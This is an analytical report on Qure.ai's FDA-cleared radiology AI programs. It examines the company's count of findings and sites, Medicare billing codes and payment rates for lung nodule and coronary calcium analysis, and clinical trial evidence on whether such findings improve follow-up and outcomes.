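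Lung nodules are the clearest case of repetition. qXR-LN marks them on X-rays, and qXR-Detect can mark them as part of its lung category. On CT, qCT LN Quant measures them, and qCT Lung finds, describes and measures them. Even if qCT LN Quant counts as only one finding, these four programs would account for 13 of the roughly 40 findings, and all 13 could concern the same nodule.

There is some reason to count the two X-ray programs separately, since doctors use qXR-LN after reading the image themselves and qXR-Detect while they read it. The evidence differs too. According to the summary the FDA (2023) published, qXR-LN found 84.1% of the nodules visible on the test X-rays and raised 0.18 false alarms per image. qXR-Detect's results cover the whole lung category, so they don't show how well it finds nodules. Even so, a hospital that already has one of these programs gains much less from the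 other than it would from a program for a new problem.

### Whether findings are a useful thing to count

The best argument for counting findings is that hospitals buy software to meet needs, and each new supplier adds work. A hospital has to negotiate a contract, check the supplier's security, connect the software to its image archive and train its staff. If one supplier covers ten needs, the hospital may be able to do most of this once. Pennic contrasts Qure.ai's approach with installing separate programs for separate problems.

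Counting FDA decisions would be unfair in a different way. qER covers four urgent problems with one clearance, so a competitor with a separate clearance for each would look four times as broad while covering the same problems. A count of findings at least reflects what qER does.

The main objection is that the total doesn't measure accuracy, because each program or category counts as one no matter how much it improves readers' scores. With help from qXR-LN, readers' scores for locating nodules rose from 0.733 to 0.810. On a similar scale, readers' scores for finding hardware rose by only 0.010 with qXR-Detect.

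The total doesn't reflect how important each finding is either. A blocked artery in the brain can cause permanent disability within hours, while a nodule's texture usually affects when a patient returns for another scan. A finding also counts even if no hospital has bought the program that reports it.

A hospital would learn more from a list of the abnormalities it wants help with, showing which program covers each one, on which type of scan, and how accurately.

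### What the 250 sites are

Qure.ai has used the figure of 250 for both US hospitals and US sites. According to a news item on *AI-Native Care Pathways*, Nasdaq used its tower in Times Square on 23 September 2026 to congratulate the company on reaching "250+ US hospitals". Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai to Introduce Care Coordination Platform, New AI Reporting Capability* (2026) shows that the company still used that wording on 29 November. A day later, the announcement of the two clearances referred to "250+ U.S. sites" in more than 20 health systems.

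Qure.ai appears to use "site" for both hospitals and clinics, since its home page describes its worldwide total of more than 5,500 once as "hospitals & clinics" and once as "sites". If the company counts its US sites the same way, some of the 250 may be clinics or outpatient imaging centres. If all 250 are hospitals, they make up about 4% of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the US.

If all 250 sites belong to the 20 health systems, the average is about 12 sites per system. Large systems could have that many, but the American customers and partners on the home page include Montrose Regional Health, which has one hospital in Colorado. Other systems would need more than 12 sites each to make up for small ones. Hospitals alone could account for that, but the total would be easier to reach if clinics were included. Both figures are minimums, so the true average could be somewhat different.

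The total also doesn't show which programs a site uses. Suppose 200 sites use only qER and 50 use all of Qure.ai's programs. The company could truthfully advertise 40 findings and 250 sites, though 200 of those sites would have only four of the findings. Neither trade report gives the number of sites for any one program.

There is little sign that the two new programs are in routine use in the US yet. The figure of 250 was public in September, more than two months before the announcement, so it can't be evidence of demand after it. Some sites could have started using qCT Lung earlier if the FDA had cleared it by then. But Hall describes both as products on display at the RSNA meeting, and neither he nor Pennic names a hospital that uses them.

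Qure.ai is also promoting a new program that the FDA has not cleared. It drafts full reports for a doctor to edit and sign, starting with reports on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News describes the program as investigational, so it should not count toward the total of cleared findings.

The number of scans each program analyzes would be a better measure of use. DeepHealth, an American competitor, has published such a figure for the European version of its chest X-ray program, which analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News. Qure.ai claims to have reached more than 50 million patients worldwide, up from 34 million in October 2025, but it doesn't break that total down by country or program.

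### The claim to be the most comprehensive

The total of more than 40 findings does little to support the claim in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* that the platform is the industry's most comprehensive for chest care, because the total includes findings in the head. The three head programs account for eight of the 20 in the simple count.

Competitors use their own units. HeartLung, an American company, announced in January 2026 that the FDA had cleared AI-CVD, which makes measurements on routine CT scans. *FDA Clears HeartLung's Imaging Platform* (2026) refers to ten "measurement domains" in one place and ten "modules" or ten "screening indications" in others. RapidAI offers more than 50 "clinical solutions", according to Imaging Technology News' *Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic Now Available on RapidAI's Enterprise Platform* (2026), but the total includes other companies' products, such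 as Optellum's nodule software.

HeartLung's ten domains can't be compared with Qure.ai's 40 findings. HeartLung counts bone density and the composition of muscle and fat as one domain, and the sizes of the aorta and the pulmonary artery as another. If it counted every output separately, as Qure.ai seems to do for nodules, its total would be well above ten.

Comparing specific tasks is fairer. The table covers all of Qure.ai's chest programs but only one program from each of the other two companies.

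| Task | Qure.ai | HeartLung's AI-CVD | DeepHealth's Chest XRay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find nodules on X-ray | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Find air or fluid around the lung on X-ray | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Find bone abnormalities on X-ray | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Find nodules on CT | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Measure coronary calcium on CT | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Measure heart valve calcium on CT | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
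| Measure the heart's chambers on CT | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Measure bone density on CT | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

Qure.ai covers both X-ray and CT, an advantage for a hospital that wants one supplier. On CT alone, HeartLung measures more parts of the body but doesn't look for nodules. HeartLung makes a similar claim to Qure.ai's, calling AI-CVD "the most comprehensive FDA-cleared opportunistic screening platform available for CT imaging". Both claims could be true, since Qure.ai's is about chest care and HeartLung's is about opportunistic screening on CT.

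Qure.ai is ahead on chest X-rays, where qXR-Detect has six categories of finding and DeepHealth's program has four. But the table understates DeepHealth's range, because the company also sells other products and was showing what it called an expanding portfolio in Chicago, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth to Demonstrate One Intelligent Experience at RSNA 2026* (2026).

Aidoc may be the most serious challenge to the claim. Besides its coronary calcium program, it has FDA-cleared triage software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. None of Qure.ai's known clearances covers that condition. A hospital that mainly wants help with chest emergencies could reasonably consider Aidoc's range more complete, even if Qure.ai's covers more findings.

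Qure.ai's range is broad, especially across X-ray and CT together, but the company has not published a comparison showing it is the broadest. Such a comparison would have to cover every competitor's full list of clearances and count the same tasks for each.

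## How Medicare pays for the two analyses

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has billing codes that may apply to both of Qure.ai's new programs. In 2026, Medicare pays hospitals $650.50 per analysis under the nodule codes that Qure.ai names for qCT Lung. It pays about $15.50 under the code for qCT CAC. Neither payment is guaranteed, and it is unclear whether the nodule codes fit everything qCT Lung does.

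### Clearance, code, rate and coverage

The FDA's clearance lets Qure.ai sell the programs but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

A billing code identifies a service on a claim. The American Medical Association maintains CPT codes, including the temporary Category III codes for new services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, creates other codes, including those that begin with G.

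A billing code and a payment rate do not imply that Medicare covers a service, as CMS regularly reminds hospitals. The rate is the amount Medicare pays if it accepts the claim, while coverage is the decision to pay for the service in a particular kind of patient. CMS makes some coverage decisions nationally and leaves most to the regional contractors that process claims.

Companies often describe a billing code as coverage. When CMS created the calcium code, HeartLung AI (2026) praised the agency for "covering" the detection of coronary calcium, but the company's press release describes only a code and a payment group.

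By law, Medicare generally pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary to diagnose or treat an illness. It pays for screening only where Congress or CMS has made an exception, as CMS has for lung cancer screening of heavy smokers. Suppose a hospital runs qCT CAC automatically on every chest CT, and a 70-year-old woman scanned to check that her pneumonia is gone gets a score of 150. Medicare could refuse to pay for the analysis because she had no heart symptoms and no doctor had asked about her arteries, even though the FDA has cleared the program and the hospital has a code and a rate for the analysis.

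The hospital could reply that, under the 2026 cholesterol guideline, doctors should act on calcium they find by chance. That helps show the result is useful, but the contractor would still decide whether the analysis was a diagnostic test or screening.

### The three codes

Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs) and pays one rate for each group. It bases most rates on costs estimated from hospitals' past claims. New services have no past claims, so CMS can put them in a "new technology" group, which covers a range of estimated costs, and Medicare pays the midpoint of that range. For example, Medicare pays $650.50 for services in group 1508, which covers costs of $601 to $700.

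Both nodule codes are for "quantitative computed tomography (CT) tissue characterization, including interpretation and report". Code 0721T is for analysis "without concurrent CT examination", such as analysis of last month's scan, and 0722T is for analysis of a scan made at the same time.

Billing code G0680 is for detecting and quantifying calcium in the coronary arteries, the aortic valve, or both through algorithmic analysis of a chest CT, with a report, according to HCPCS Data's *HCPCS Code G0680*.

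| | 0721T | 0722T | G0680 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan analyzed | Earlier CT | Current CT | Chest CT |
| In effect since | 1 July 2022 | 1 July 2022 | 1 April 2026 |
| Payment group | 1508 | 1508 | 1492 |
| Rate in 2026 | $650.50 | $650.50 | $15.50 |
| Proposed rate for 2027 | $650.50 | $650.50 | Probably unchanged |
| Patient's share in 2026 | $130.10 | $130.10 | $3.10 |

The rates for the nodule codes come from an ACR summary. The rate for G0680 is the midpoint of group 1492, which covers costs of $11 to $20. After meeting Medicare's yearly deductible for outpatient care ($283 in 2026), the patient owes 20% of the rate. Many patients have extra insurance that pays some or all of that 20%.

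The 2027 figures are from the rule that CMS proposed in July. Under that proposal, imaging software already in a new technology group would stay there. This should include G0680, although the ACR's table of software codes omits it. CMS issued the final rule in early November, and hospitals should check its fee tables before budgeting. CMS sometimes reverses its decisions. For example, Hall (2026) reports in *CMS Reverses Decision and Issues New Outpatient CPT Code for Ultrasound-Based QTscan* that the agency will now pay for outpatient exams with a breast ultrasound device, after earlier deciding not to.

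Medicare pays the same amount under G0680 whether a program measures calcium in the coronary arteries, the aortic valve or both. The code's wording fits only one of qCT CAC's two uses. A dedicated heart scan for calcium has its own CPT code, 75571, which already includes measuring the calcium, so a hospital probably can't bill G0680 as well. Outside hospitals, Medicare's contractors set the price for G0680.

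None of the three descriptions limits how often a hospital can bill, but Medicare's contractors can refuse to pay for repeat analyses that serve no purpose. They could easily refuse repeat calcium scoring, because a patient with a suspicious nodule might have three chest CTs in a year, and a coronary calcium score changes little in that time. Repeating the nodule analysis is easier to justify, since growth between scans is one of the main signs of cancer.

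### Whether the nodule codes fit qCT Lung

Pennic describes 0721T and 0722T as codes for "quantitative tissue characterization of lung nodules". The codes require the software to characterize tissue quantitatively, but their official wording doesn't mention lungs or nodules, so they could apply to other organs too.

qCT Lung does three kinds of work, and they fit the wording to different degrees. Finding a nodule is detection, which the codes don't mention. Measuring its diameter and volume is quantitative but describes its size, not its tissue. Reporting texture and calcification does characterize tissue, but "part-solid" is a category and not a number. The wording is a more natural fit for programs such as Optellum's, which turn a nodule's appearance into a numerical score.

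A hospital could reasonably argue that qCT Lung's outputs qualify when taken together, but a contractor could reject that argument. The argument is stronger if the program also reports a nodule's density in Hounsfield units, as qCT LN Quant does.

Medicare is unlikely to pay for software that only detects nodules. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola says CMS is reluctant largely because paying for detection might duplicate existing codes. Medicare already pays a radiologist to read the whole scan, which includes looking for nodules. Nicola is more optimistic about programs that take measurements, which are gaining outpatient payment, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026).

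If qCT Lung finds no nodules on a scan, there is no tissue to characterize, and the hospital should probably not bill 0722T. It would have to pay for running the software on those patients out of its other income.

### Billing both analyses on one scan

Suppose a 68-year-old man with a long-lasting cough has a routine chest CT without contrast at a hospital's outpatient department. qCT Lung finds a 9 mm part-solid nodule, and qCT CAC gives him a calcium score of 320. At the national rates for 2026, the hospital would bill:

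| Service | Code | Medicare rate | Patient's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT without contrast | 71250 | $106.81 | $21.36 |
| Nodule analysis | 0722T | $650.50 | $130.10 |
| Calcium analysis | G0680 | $15.50 | $3.10 |
| Total | | $772.81 | $154.56 |

Medicare's payments for the two software analyses total $666, more than six times its payment for the scan. Of that, $650.50 is for the nodule analysis, billed under code 0722T, and $15.50 is for the coronary calcium analysis.

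For the hospital to receive both software payments:

- The man must be an outpatient, and Medicare must cover the scan itself.
- The contractor must accept qCT Lung's output as quantitative tissue characterization.
- His medical record must show why he needed each analysis. The nodule is a good reason for the first, but a cough is a weak reason for the second.
- A clinician must interpret the nodule result, and the hospital must have a report of each analysis.
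- Medicare's automatic billing checks must allow the two codes on the same claim.

About half of people on Medicare belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but they can require prior approval and negotiate their own rates with hospitals.

Medicare charges eligible patients nothing for a lung cancer screening scan, but it isn't clear that this exemption covers software analysis. A patient could unexpectedly owe $130.10 for the software's description of a nodule, even if the nodule turned out to be harmless.

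Medicare's payment for the scan will probably rise slightly in 2027. CMS proposed $118.46 for the scan's payment group, but Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that the final general increase is smaller than the proposed one. CMS also proposed lower payments for scans without contrast at many off-campus hospital departments. The general increase doesn't affect the new technology rates, which are fixed dollar amounts.

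### Decisions by Medicare and private insurers in 2025 and 2026

Medicare has been paying for more imaging software but has not settled on a general method. In 2025 CMS asked for comments on how to pay for such software, according to ACR's *Contact Your Lawmakers to Cosponsor the ROOT Act*. That year's final rule set a rate of $950.50 for software that analyzes coronary plaque on CT angiograms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). The billing code G0680 followed in April 2026.

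The July 2026 proposal would put all such products under one label, "Software as a Medical Service", and use 2027 as a transitional year. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, reports that the label would apply to 36 codes. CMS would move 21 of them from ordinary payment groups to new technology groups with similar rates. For example, the rate for software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries would fall from $877.34 to $850.50. CMS has not yet decided how to set these rates in the long run.

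Medicare normally makes one payment for an entire inpatient hospital stay, and that payment covers any software used. It sometimes adds a temporary payment for new technology. CMS approved an add-on of up to $137.53 per case for an Aidoc triage program that flags urgent findings on body CTs, according to ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*.

CMS is also making these add-ons harder to get. Products with breakthrough designation have had an easier route, but CMS will close it to new applicants starting with the 2028 round. Every applicant will then have to show that its product substantially improves care. The American College of Cardiology objected, according to its *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). The outpatient codes for Qure.ai's programs don't have this requirement.

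The clearest decisions by private insurers concern plaque analysis, which Aetna, Humana, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare have agreed to cover, according to the software maker Elucid in AuntMinnie's *Elucid anticipates broader adoption of coronary plaque analysis*. These decisions are a poor guide to whether they will cover qCT CAC. Plaque analysis uses a CT angiogram, which doctors usually order when they suspect heart disease, whereas qCT CAC will often run on people whose doctors were not looking for it.

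Neither trade report on Qure.ai's clearances names a private insurer that pays for either analysis. Nanox's *Coding and Reimbursement Guide*, written for users of a competing calcium program, advises hospitals to check each insurer's policy and whether it requires prior approval.

### The dispute over separate payment

Developers say hospitals won't adopt this kind of software widely unless someone pays for it. In Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered opportunistic screening*, Bunkerhill co-founder Nishith Khandwala points to the extra costs of starting a screening program. Medicare had no way to pay for such programs before G0680.

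The best argument for separate payment is that the hospital pays for the software while others get most of the benefit. If qCT CAC leads a man to take a statin and he avoids a heart attack ten years later, he and his insurer benefit, while the radiology department gets only a bill and more results to report. A hospital that considered only its own budget could reasonably turn down a program that would help patients.

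Critics object that a fee for every scan rewards hospitals for using the software more, whether or not it helps patients. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 outpatient chest CTs a year on Medicare patients, and 3,000 of the scans show a nodule. If Medicare accepted every claim, the hospital would receive about $1.95 million for the nodule analyses and $155,000 for the calcium analyses, even if none of the results changed a patient's treatment.

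The way CMS sets new technology rates adds to the concern, because it bases them on an estimate of what a service costs the hospital, which for software is mostly the developer's price. A higher price can therefore lead to a higher rate, which makes the price easier for hospitals to afford. Under the 2027 proposal, CMS would keep the existing rates even where it has claims data that might justify different ones.

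The critics' case is much stronger for the nodule codes than for G0680. The $15.50 payment for G0680 has to cover both the software and the work of reporting the result, so few hospitals would run qCT CAC just for the money. It may be too little to persuade the hospitals that developers hope to win over. The nodule codes pay $650.50, so a hospital could make a large profit if its software is cheap, but neither trade report gives Qure.ai's prices.

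Medicare could instead include the software in its payment for the scan. Hospitals would then buy programs that save radiologists time or prevent costly mistakes, but they would have little financial reason to look for heart disease on a lung scan. Or Medicare could pay separately for the software for a few years, on condition that hospitals collect data on what happens to patients. CMS already does this for some other new technologies, under a policy called coverage with evidence development. This approach would suit opportunistic screening well because the payment would help produce the evidence that critics want.

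## Whether the findings lead to treatment and better health

qCT Lung and qCT CAC can improve a patient's health only if someone treats that patient differently because of them. The medical case for the two programs depends on five claims:

1. Doctors miss important nodules and calcium on chest CTs, or don't act on them.
2. The software reports these findings.
3. The report reaches someone responsible for the patient.
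4. That doctor and the patient act on it.
5. Acting on it does more good than harm.

Losses at each step compound. If the software reported 80% of the neglected findings, 80% of those reports reached the right doctor, and 80% of those doctors acted, about half of the patients with such findings would get treatment (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

Researchers have documented the neglect of coronary calcium well, and in one small trial, telling doctors and patients about it led to more treatment. No trial has yet shown that using AI to read chest CTs helps people live longer or have fewer heart attacks.

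### How often doctors miss findings or leave them alone

Radiologists often see coronary calcium without drawing attention to it. *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening* reports on a screening study in Australia and Canada in which 705 participants had calcium as an incidental finding. The radiologists' reports left it out for only 32 of them, 14 of whom had moderate to severe calcium. But severe calcium appeared in the report's conclusion, the part a busy doctor is most likely to read, for only 33 of the 71 people who had it.

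Calcium is probably reported less often on routine scans than on scans in a research project. *Calcium Hides the Clue*, a study of cardiac arrest survivors, cites work by Williams and colleagues in which only 44% of CT reports for patients known to have calcium mentioned it.

*Risk of incidental coronary calcium on chest CT scans* found that only 26% of people with an incidental calcium score of 100 or more were taking statins, although their estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event was 24%. A risk that high would usually justify a statin without a scan, so hospitals could have identified many of these people from their ordinary health records.

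Figures for missed nodules are harder to apply to qCT Lung because many come from chest X-rays. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites 14 studies in which radiologists missed between 5.3% and 90.0% of lung cancers on X-rays. The range is so wide partly because a faint shadow looks obvious to someone who already knows where the tumour is. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers used AI to recheck 25,104 X-rays and found relevant unreported findings on 47, or 0.2%. This is a share of all X-rays rather than of cancers, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures. Radiologists miss less on CT, where ribs and vessels don't overlap the lungs, but the reader studies for competing programs show they still miss some nodules.

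The larger problem is that many people don't get timely follow-up after a radiologist reports a nodule. In *Lung-Reporting and Data System Category (Lung-RADS) and Adherence*, Shrestha, Gould and colleagues (2026) followed 4,518 people at three US health systems whose lung screening scans needed early follow-up. Only 28.5% received it on time. The paper cites a rate of about 63% in the Veterans Health Administration and about 95% adherence in the National Lung Screening Trial, where researchers tracked participants closely. A US cohort described in *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* had a rate of 42.6%, ranging from 30% for the least suspicious nodules that needed follow-up to 68% for the most suspicious.

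The 28.5% is low partly because Shrestha and colleagues used narrow time windows. Patients in the mildest positive category had to have a CT between 150 and 210 days after the first scan. A patient who came back on day 215 counted as a failure, as did one whose doctor was worried and ordered the CT on day 140.

Missing a follow-up scan is also often harmless, since most nodules are benign. In *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a nationwide study, more than 30% of patients had no follow-up chest CT within a year of their nodule diagnosis. Of those who had no scan and were alive and cancer-free about a month after that year ended, fewer than 1% were later found to have lung cancer. Some of their doctors may have sensibly decided that a scan was unnecessary.

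The delay matters for a minority of patients. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025) describes a US study of 314 patients with nodules. Doctors departed from evidence-based care for 22% of them, and 14.5% of that group, about 10 patients, had a delayed cancer diagnosis. No patient whose care followed the guidelines had such a delay.

### Whether better detection addresses the neglect

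How accurately the new programs detect and measure is still unknown, but they address the two kinds of neglect to different degrees. Radiologists leave calcium out of their conclusions, and qCT CAC could fix that directly by giving them a score and a risk group for every scan.

By contrast, most patients in the studies of nodule follow-up had nodules that a radiologist had already found and reported, and the failure came later, in follow-up. qCT Lung's detection can't help those patients, and it could make matters worse by adding small nodules to a system that already loses track of many patients with larger ones.

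Findings from AI software can easily go without follow-up, as happened with chest X-rays in South Korea. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* covers patients at clinics that did not specialize in lungs. After AI flagged a possible nodule, only 31.7% of patients (512 people) had a chest CT. Of those, 71.5% had a real nodule and 36 people (7%) had lung cancer. If the patients who had no CT were at similar risk, AI had flagged dozens more cancers that nobody followed up. Their risk was probably lower, because doctors tend to send the most worrying cases for a scan, but it is unlikely that none had cancer.

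### qTrack and the handover to a doctor

Qure.ai offers qTrack to address this problem. According to Pennic, Warier said in the announcement of the two clearances that the company's platform "makes sure those findings reach a specialist". A day earlier, the company had launched a new version of qTrack built on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

According to Imaging Technology News, hospitals can use the new version to build, test and run their own care protocols. For example, a hospital could turn its nodule guideline into a workflow. If a radiologist reported a solid 7 mm nodule, the system would check the patient's age, smoking history and earlier scans, and determine that a CT is due in 6 to 12 months. It would then prepare the order or referral and alert someone if the scan wasn't done on time.

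Pennic describes the referrals and long-term follow-up as "clinician-overseen". That could mean that a doctor approves each referral before it goes out, or only that a nurse can view the agents' actions on a dashboard. Neither trade report says who checks that the system has read the health record correctly, or who decides that a patient needs no more follow-up. Closing a case is the riskiest of these steps because, if an agent wrongly takes a patient off the list, nobody may notice until the patient has symptoms, whereas somebody will probably notice an unnecessary reminder.

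qTrack's regulatory status is also unclear. It does not appear among the company's known FDA clearances, and neither trade report mentions one. It may not need one, because US law generally doesn't treat software that only keeps lists, sends reminders and books appointments as a medical device. The answer could be different for a version that chooses the follow-up for a particular patient, especially if the doctor can't see how it reached its choice.

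Qure.ai advertises that qTrack facilitates follow-up for 78% of patients with incidental nodules, but it doesn't define follow-up or give a comparison group. Without a comparison, the size of any improvement is unknown. In the studies of tracking systems that Aunger and colleagues reviewed, between 21% and 65% of patients completed follow-up without such a system. A rise to 78% would be useful even from 65%, but the improvement would be much larger from 21%.

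Those studies suggest that tracking works in general. All of them reported an improvement, and in the most successful one, follow-up rose from about 25% to 90%. However, Aunger and colleagues rated 20 of the 21 non-randomized studies in their review as having a serious or critical risk of bias. Many compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a system, so other changes at the hospital could account for part of the gain.

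The one randomized trial of a tracking system found a smaller effect. Software read the radiology reports to identify patients who needed more imaging, then tracked them and sent reminders. Of the tracked patients, 70% completed their follow-up, compared with 54% of those who got a single text message. An increase of 16 percentage points would be a good result for qTrack too.

Another trial in the review gives reason for caution about relying on automatic messages. Researchers told patients about incidental findings by letter, telephone or online portal. Follow-up was 59% with letters and 60% with calls, but only 36% with the portal, compared with 53% with usual care. Patients still liked the portal best.

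### What doctors and patients do about calcium

The most relevant trial for qCT CAC is NOTIFY-1, run at Stanford's hospital system. Researchers ran a deep-learning program on old ungated chest CTs of 2,113 people who had no known disease of the arteries and no statin prescription. The program found calcium in 424 of them. After further exclusions, the researchers randomly assigned 194 of these people to usual care or to a notice sent to both the patient and their primary care doctor. The notice included a picture of the patient's calcium and the guideline's advice on statins.

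A radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 of the 194. Within six months, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of the 87 in usual care (6.9%).

Both groups had been through the same AI screening, so the trial tested the notice, not the software. A radiologist who had found the calcium by eye could have sent the same notice. The software made the search practical, since nobody would pay radiologists to reread thousands of old scans. The result also depended on the radiologist checking the software's work and rejecting 21 of the 194 cases (11%).

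Almost half of the notified patients had no statin prescription after six months. Some probably had good reasons, such as past side effects. A prescription also doesn't guarantee better health, because many people stop taking statins.

Calcium scores seem to help patients stay on statins. In the CorCal Outcomes trial, researchers at Intermountain Health in the US based statin recommendations on a calcium scan in one group and on ordinary risk factors in the other. Patients who were recommended statins because of their scan were much more likely to keep taking them (62% against 23%), according to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026). Seeing their own arteries may persuade patients more than a calculated risk percentage does.

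Calcium scans can also reduce treatment. In ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial with more than 43,000 participants, doctors had grounds to treat 30.7% of men after a calcium scan, compared with 43.2% after an ordinary risk assessment, according to *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults using coronary artery calcium*. The figures for women were 16.8% and 26.7%. NOTIFY-1 increased treatment because it looked for untreated people who already had calcium. A hospital that runs qCT CAC on everyone should expect new prescriptions for people with calcium and fewer prescriptions for people whose score is zero.

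### Which trials tested AI

None of the large trials tested whether AI reading of chest CTs improves health. The table shows what researchers randomly assigned in each trial, which determines what the results can prove.

| Trial | Groups compared | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| NOTIFY-1 | Notice about calcium or usual care | Found the calcium in both groups |
| DANCAVAS and DANCAVAS 2 | Invitation to heart screening or no invitation | Not tested |
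| CorCal Outcomes | Statin advice based on calcium or on risk factors | Not tested |
| NLST | CT screening or chest X-ray screening | Not tested |
| NELSON | CT screening or no screening | Not tested |
| LungIMPACT | AI moves suspicious X-rays up the queue or does not | Read the X-rays in both groups |

### Trials of heart screening

DANCAVAS included every man aged 65 to 74 in 15 Danish municipalities. Researchers invited 16,736 of them to a screening examination and left 29,790 to their usual care without telling them about the trial. The examination included a heart CT without contrast, blood pressure measurements and blood tests. Researchers advised men whose coronary calcium was above the median for their age to take a statin and aspirin.

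After 5.6 years, 12.6% of the invited men and 13.1% of those not invited had died. The hazard ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.00), so the death rate was about 5% lower in the invited group. The researchers could not rule out chance because the interval extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect.

The same researchers later asked men of that age what they would want from screening. Diederichsen, Mejldal and colleagues (2024), in *User-defined outcomes of the Danish cardiovascular screening (DANCAVAS) trial*, report that most cared about preventing strokes and heart attacks. By this measure screening helped: 10.8% of the invited men had a stroke or heart attack over 6.4 years, compared with 11.5% of those not invited. Doctors would have to invite 148 men to prevent one such event within six years. The researchers chose this outcome before the survey was complete but after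 the main result was known, which weakens the evidence.

Screening also caused harm. Bleeding inside the skull affected 1.9% of the invited men and 1.7% of the others. For every 1,000 men invited, about seven fewer had a stroke or heart attack and about three more had a bleed. Some of these bleeds also count as strokes, so the two figures overlap.

In DANCAVAS 2, the researchers tried the same approach on 31,268 men aged 60 to 64. ESC (2025) reports that 9.3% of the invited men and 9.9% of the others died over seven years, a difference that could again be due to chance. Severe bleeding was more common among the invited men, at 6.0% compared with 5.1%. Axel Diederichsen, who led the trial, attributed the bleeding to aspirin and said doctors should use it very selectively in men of this age, even those with calcium.

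qCT CAC's supporters can fairly reply that the harm came mostly from aspirin and the benefit probably from statins, so a hospital could keep one without the other. It would also use scans that patients have already had. On the other hand, the Danish examination included much more than a calcium score. Some of the benefit may have come from treating high blood pressure or repairing aneurysms, and qCT CAC does neither.

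CorCal Outcomes comes closer to isolating the effect of the calcium score. Among its 5,772 participants, 2.7% of each group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed a procedure to open an artery over 4.2 years. Too few people had an event for the trial to show whether calcium scoring changes the risk. Its confidence interval runs from 29% fewer events with calcium scoring to 38% more.

The two groups may also have taken similar amounts of statins. Doctors recommended statins more than three times as often in the risk-factor group, but patients in the calcium group were 2.7 times as likely to keep taking them. If the amounts were similar, calcium scoring achieved about the same result with far fewer people advised to take a daily pill, which is an advantage even if it prevents no extra heart attacks.

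As of April 2026, no randomized trial had reported whether acting on calcium in ordinary chest CTs prevents heart attacks or deaths, according to *Coronary artery calcium score*. Researchers running a successor to NOTIFY-1 plan to compare cardiovascular events over ten years, which should eventually provide an answer. UCLA also lists a trial at several health systems in which researchers use AI to look for calcium on existing chest CTs and notify patients and doctors. That trial measures cholesterol treatment, so it should finish sooner but will provide less evidence about heart attacks and deaths.

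### Trials of lung cancer screening

The evidence that acting on nodules saves lives is much better, at least for people who have smoked heavily. In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), 53,454 Americans had three yearly screenings with either low-dose CT or a chest X-ray. The CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer. In NELSON, researchers compared up to four CT scans with no screening, and after ten years lung cancer deaths among men were 24% lower in the CT group.

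Radiologists got these results without today's AI, although NELSON did use software to measure nodule volumes. The trials therefore support screening but can't show that adding qCT Lung would save more lives. Researchers would have to compare screening with and without qCT Lung to find out. The extra benefit would probably be small in a well-run programme where radiologists already find most cancers. It could be larger where scans are read in a hurry or by people with less experience.

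Follow-up may matter more than detection here as well. Shrestha and colleagues cite a simulation in which screening prevents 501 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people when yearly attendance is 100%, but only 175 when it is 29%. (The article says that deaths themselves fall with attendance, which must be a mistake, since missing screening would not reduce deaths.) In their own study, only 21.7% of people with a negative first scan had another CT 11 to 15 months later.

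The trials also leave out many of the patients on whom hospitals would use qCT Lung, such as people who have never smoked and are having a CT for a cough or a fall. Doctors can't assume that these patients would benefit as much, because fewer of their nodules are cancer. But Aunger and colleagues cite a US study of 22,886 people in which only 54% of the patients with lung cancer would have qualified for screening. For the others, an incidental nodule is one of the few chances to find the cancer early.

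### LungIMPACT, the largest trial of Qure.ai's software

Qure.ai's chest X-ray program, qXR, was tested in a randomized trial in the UK's National Health Service. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analyzed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five hospital trusts. qXR read all of them, and on randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious ones to the front of the reporting queue.

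| Median time from X-ray | With prioritization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report improved significantly. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritize X-rays in this setting.

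Patients got their reports 13 hours sooner, but the typical diagnosis took more than six weeks. Even if the full 13 hours had carried through to diagnosis, the wait would have been only about 1% shorter. Most of the delay came later, while patients waited for CT scans and appointments, which the software did not speed up.

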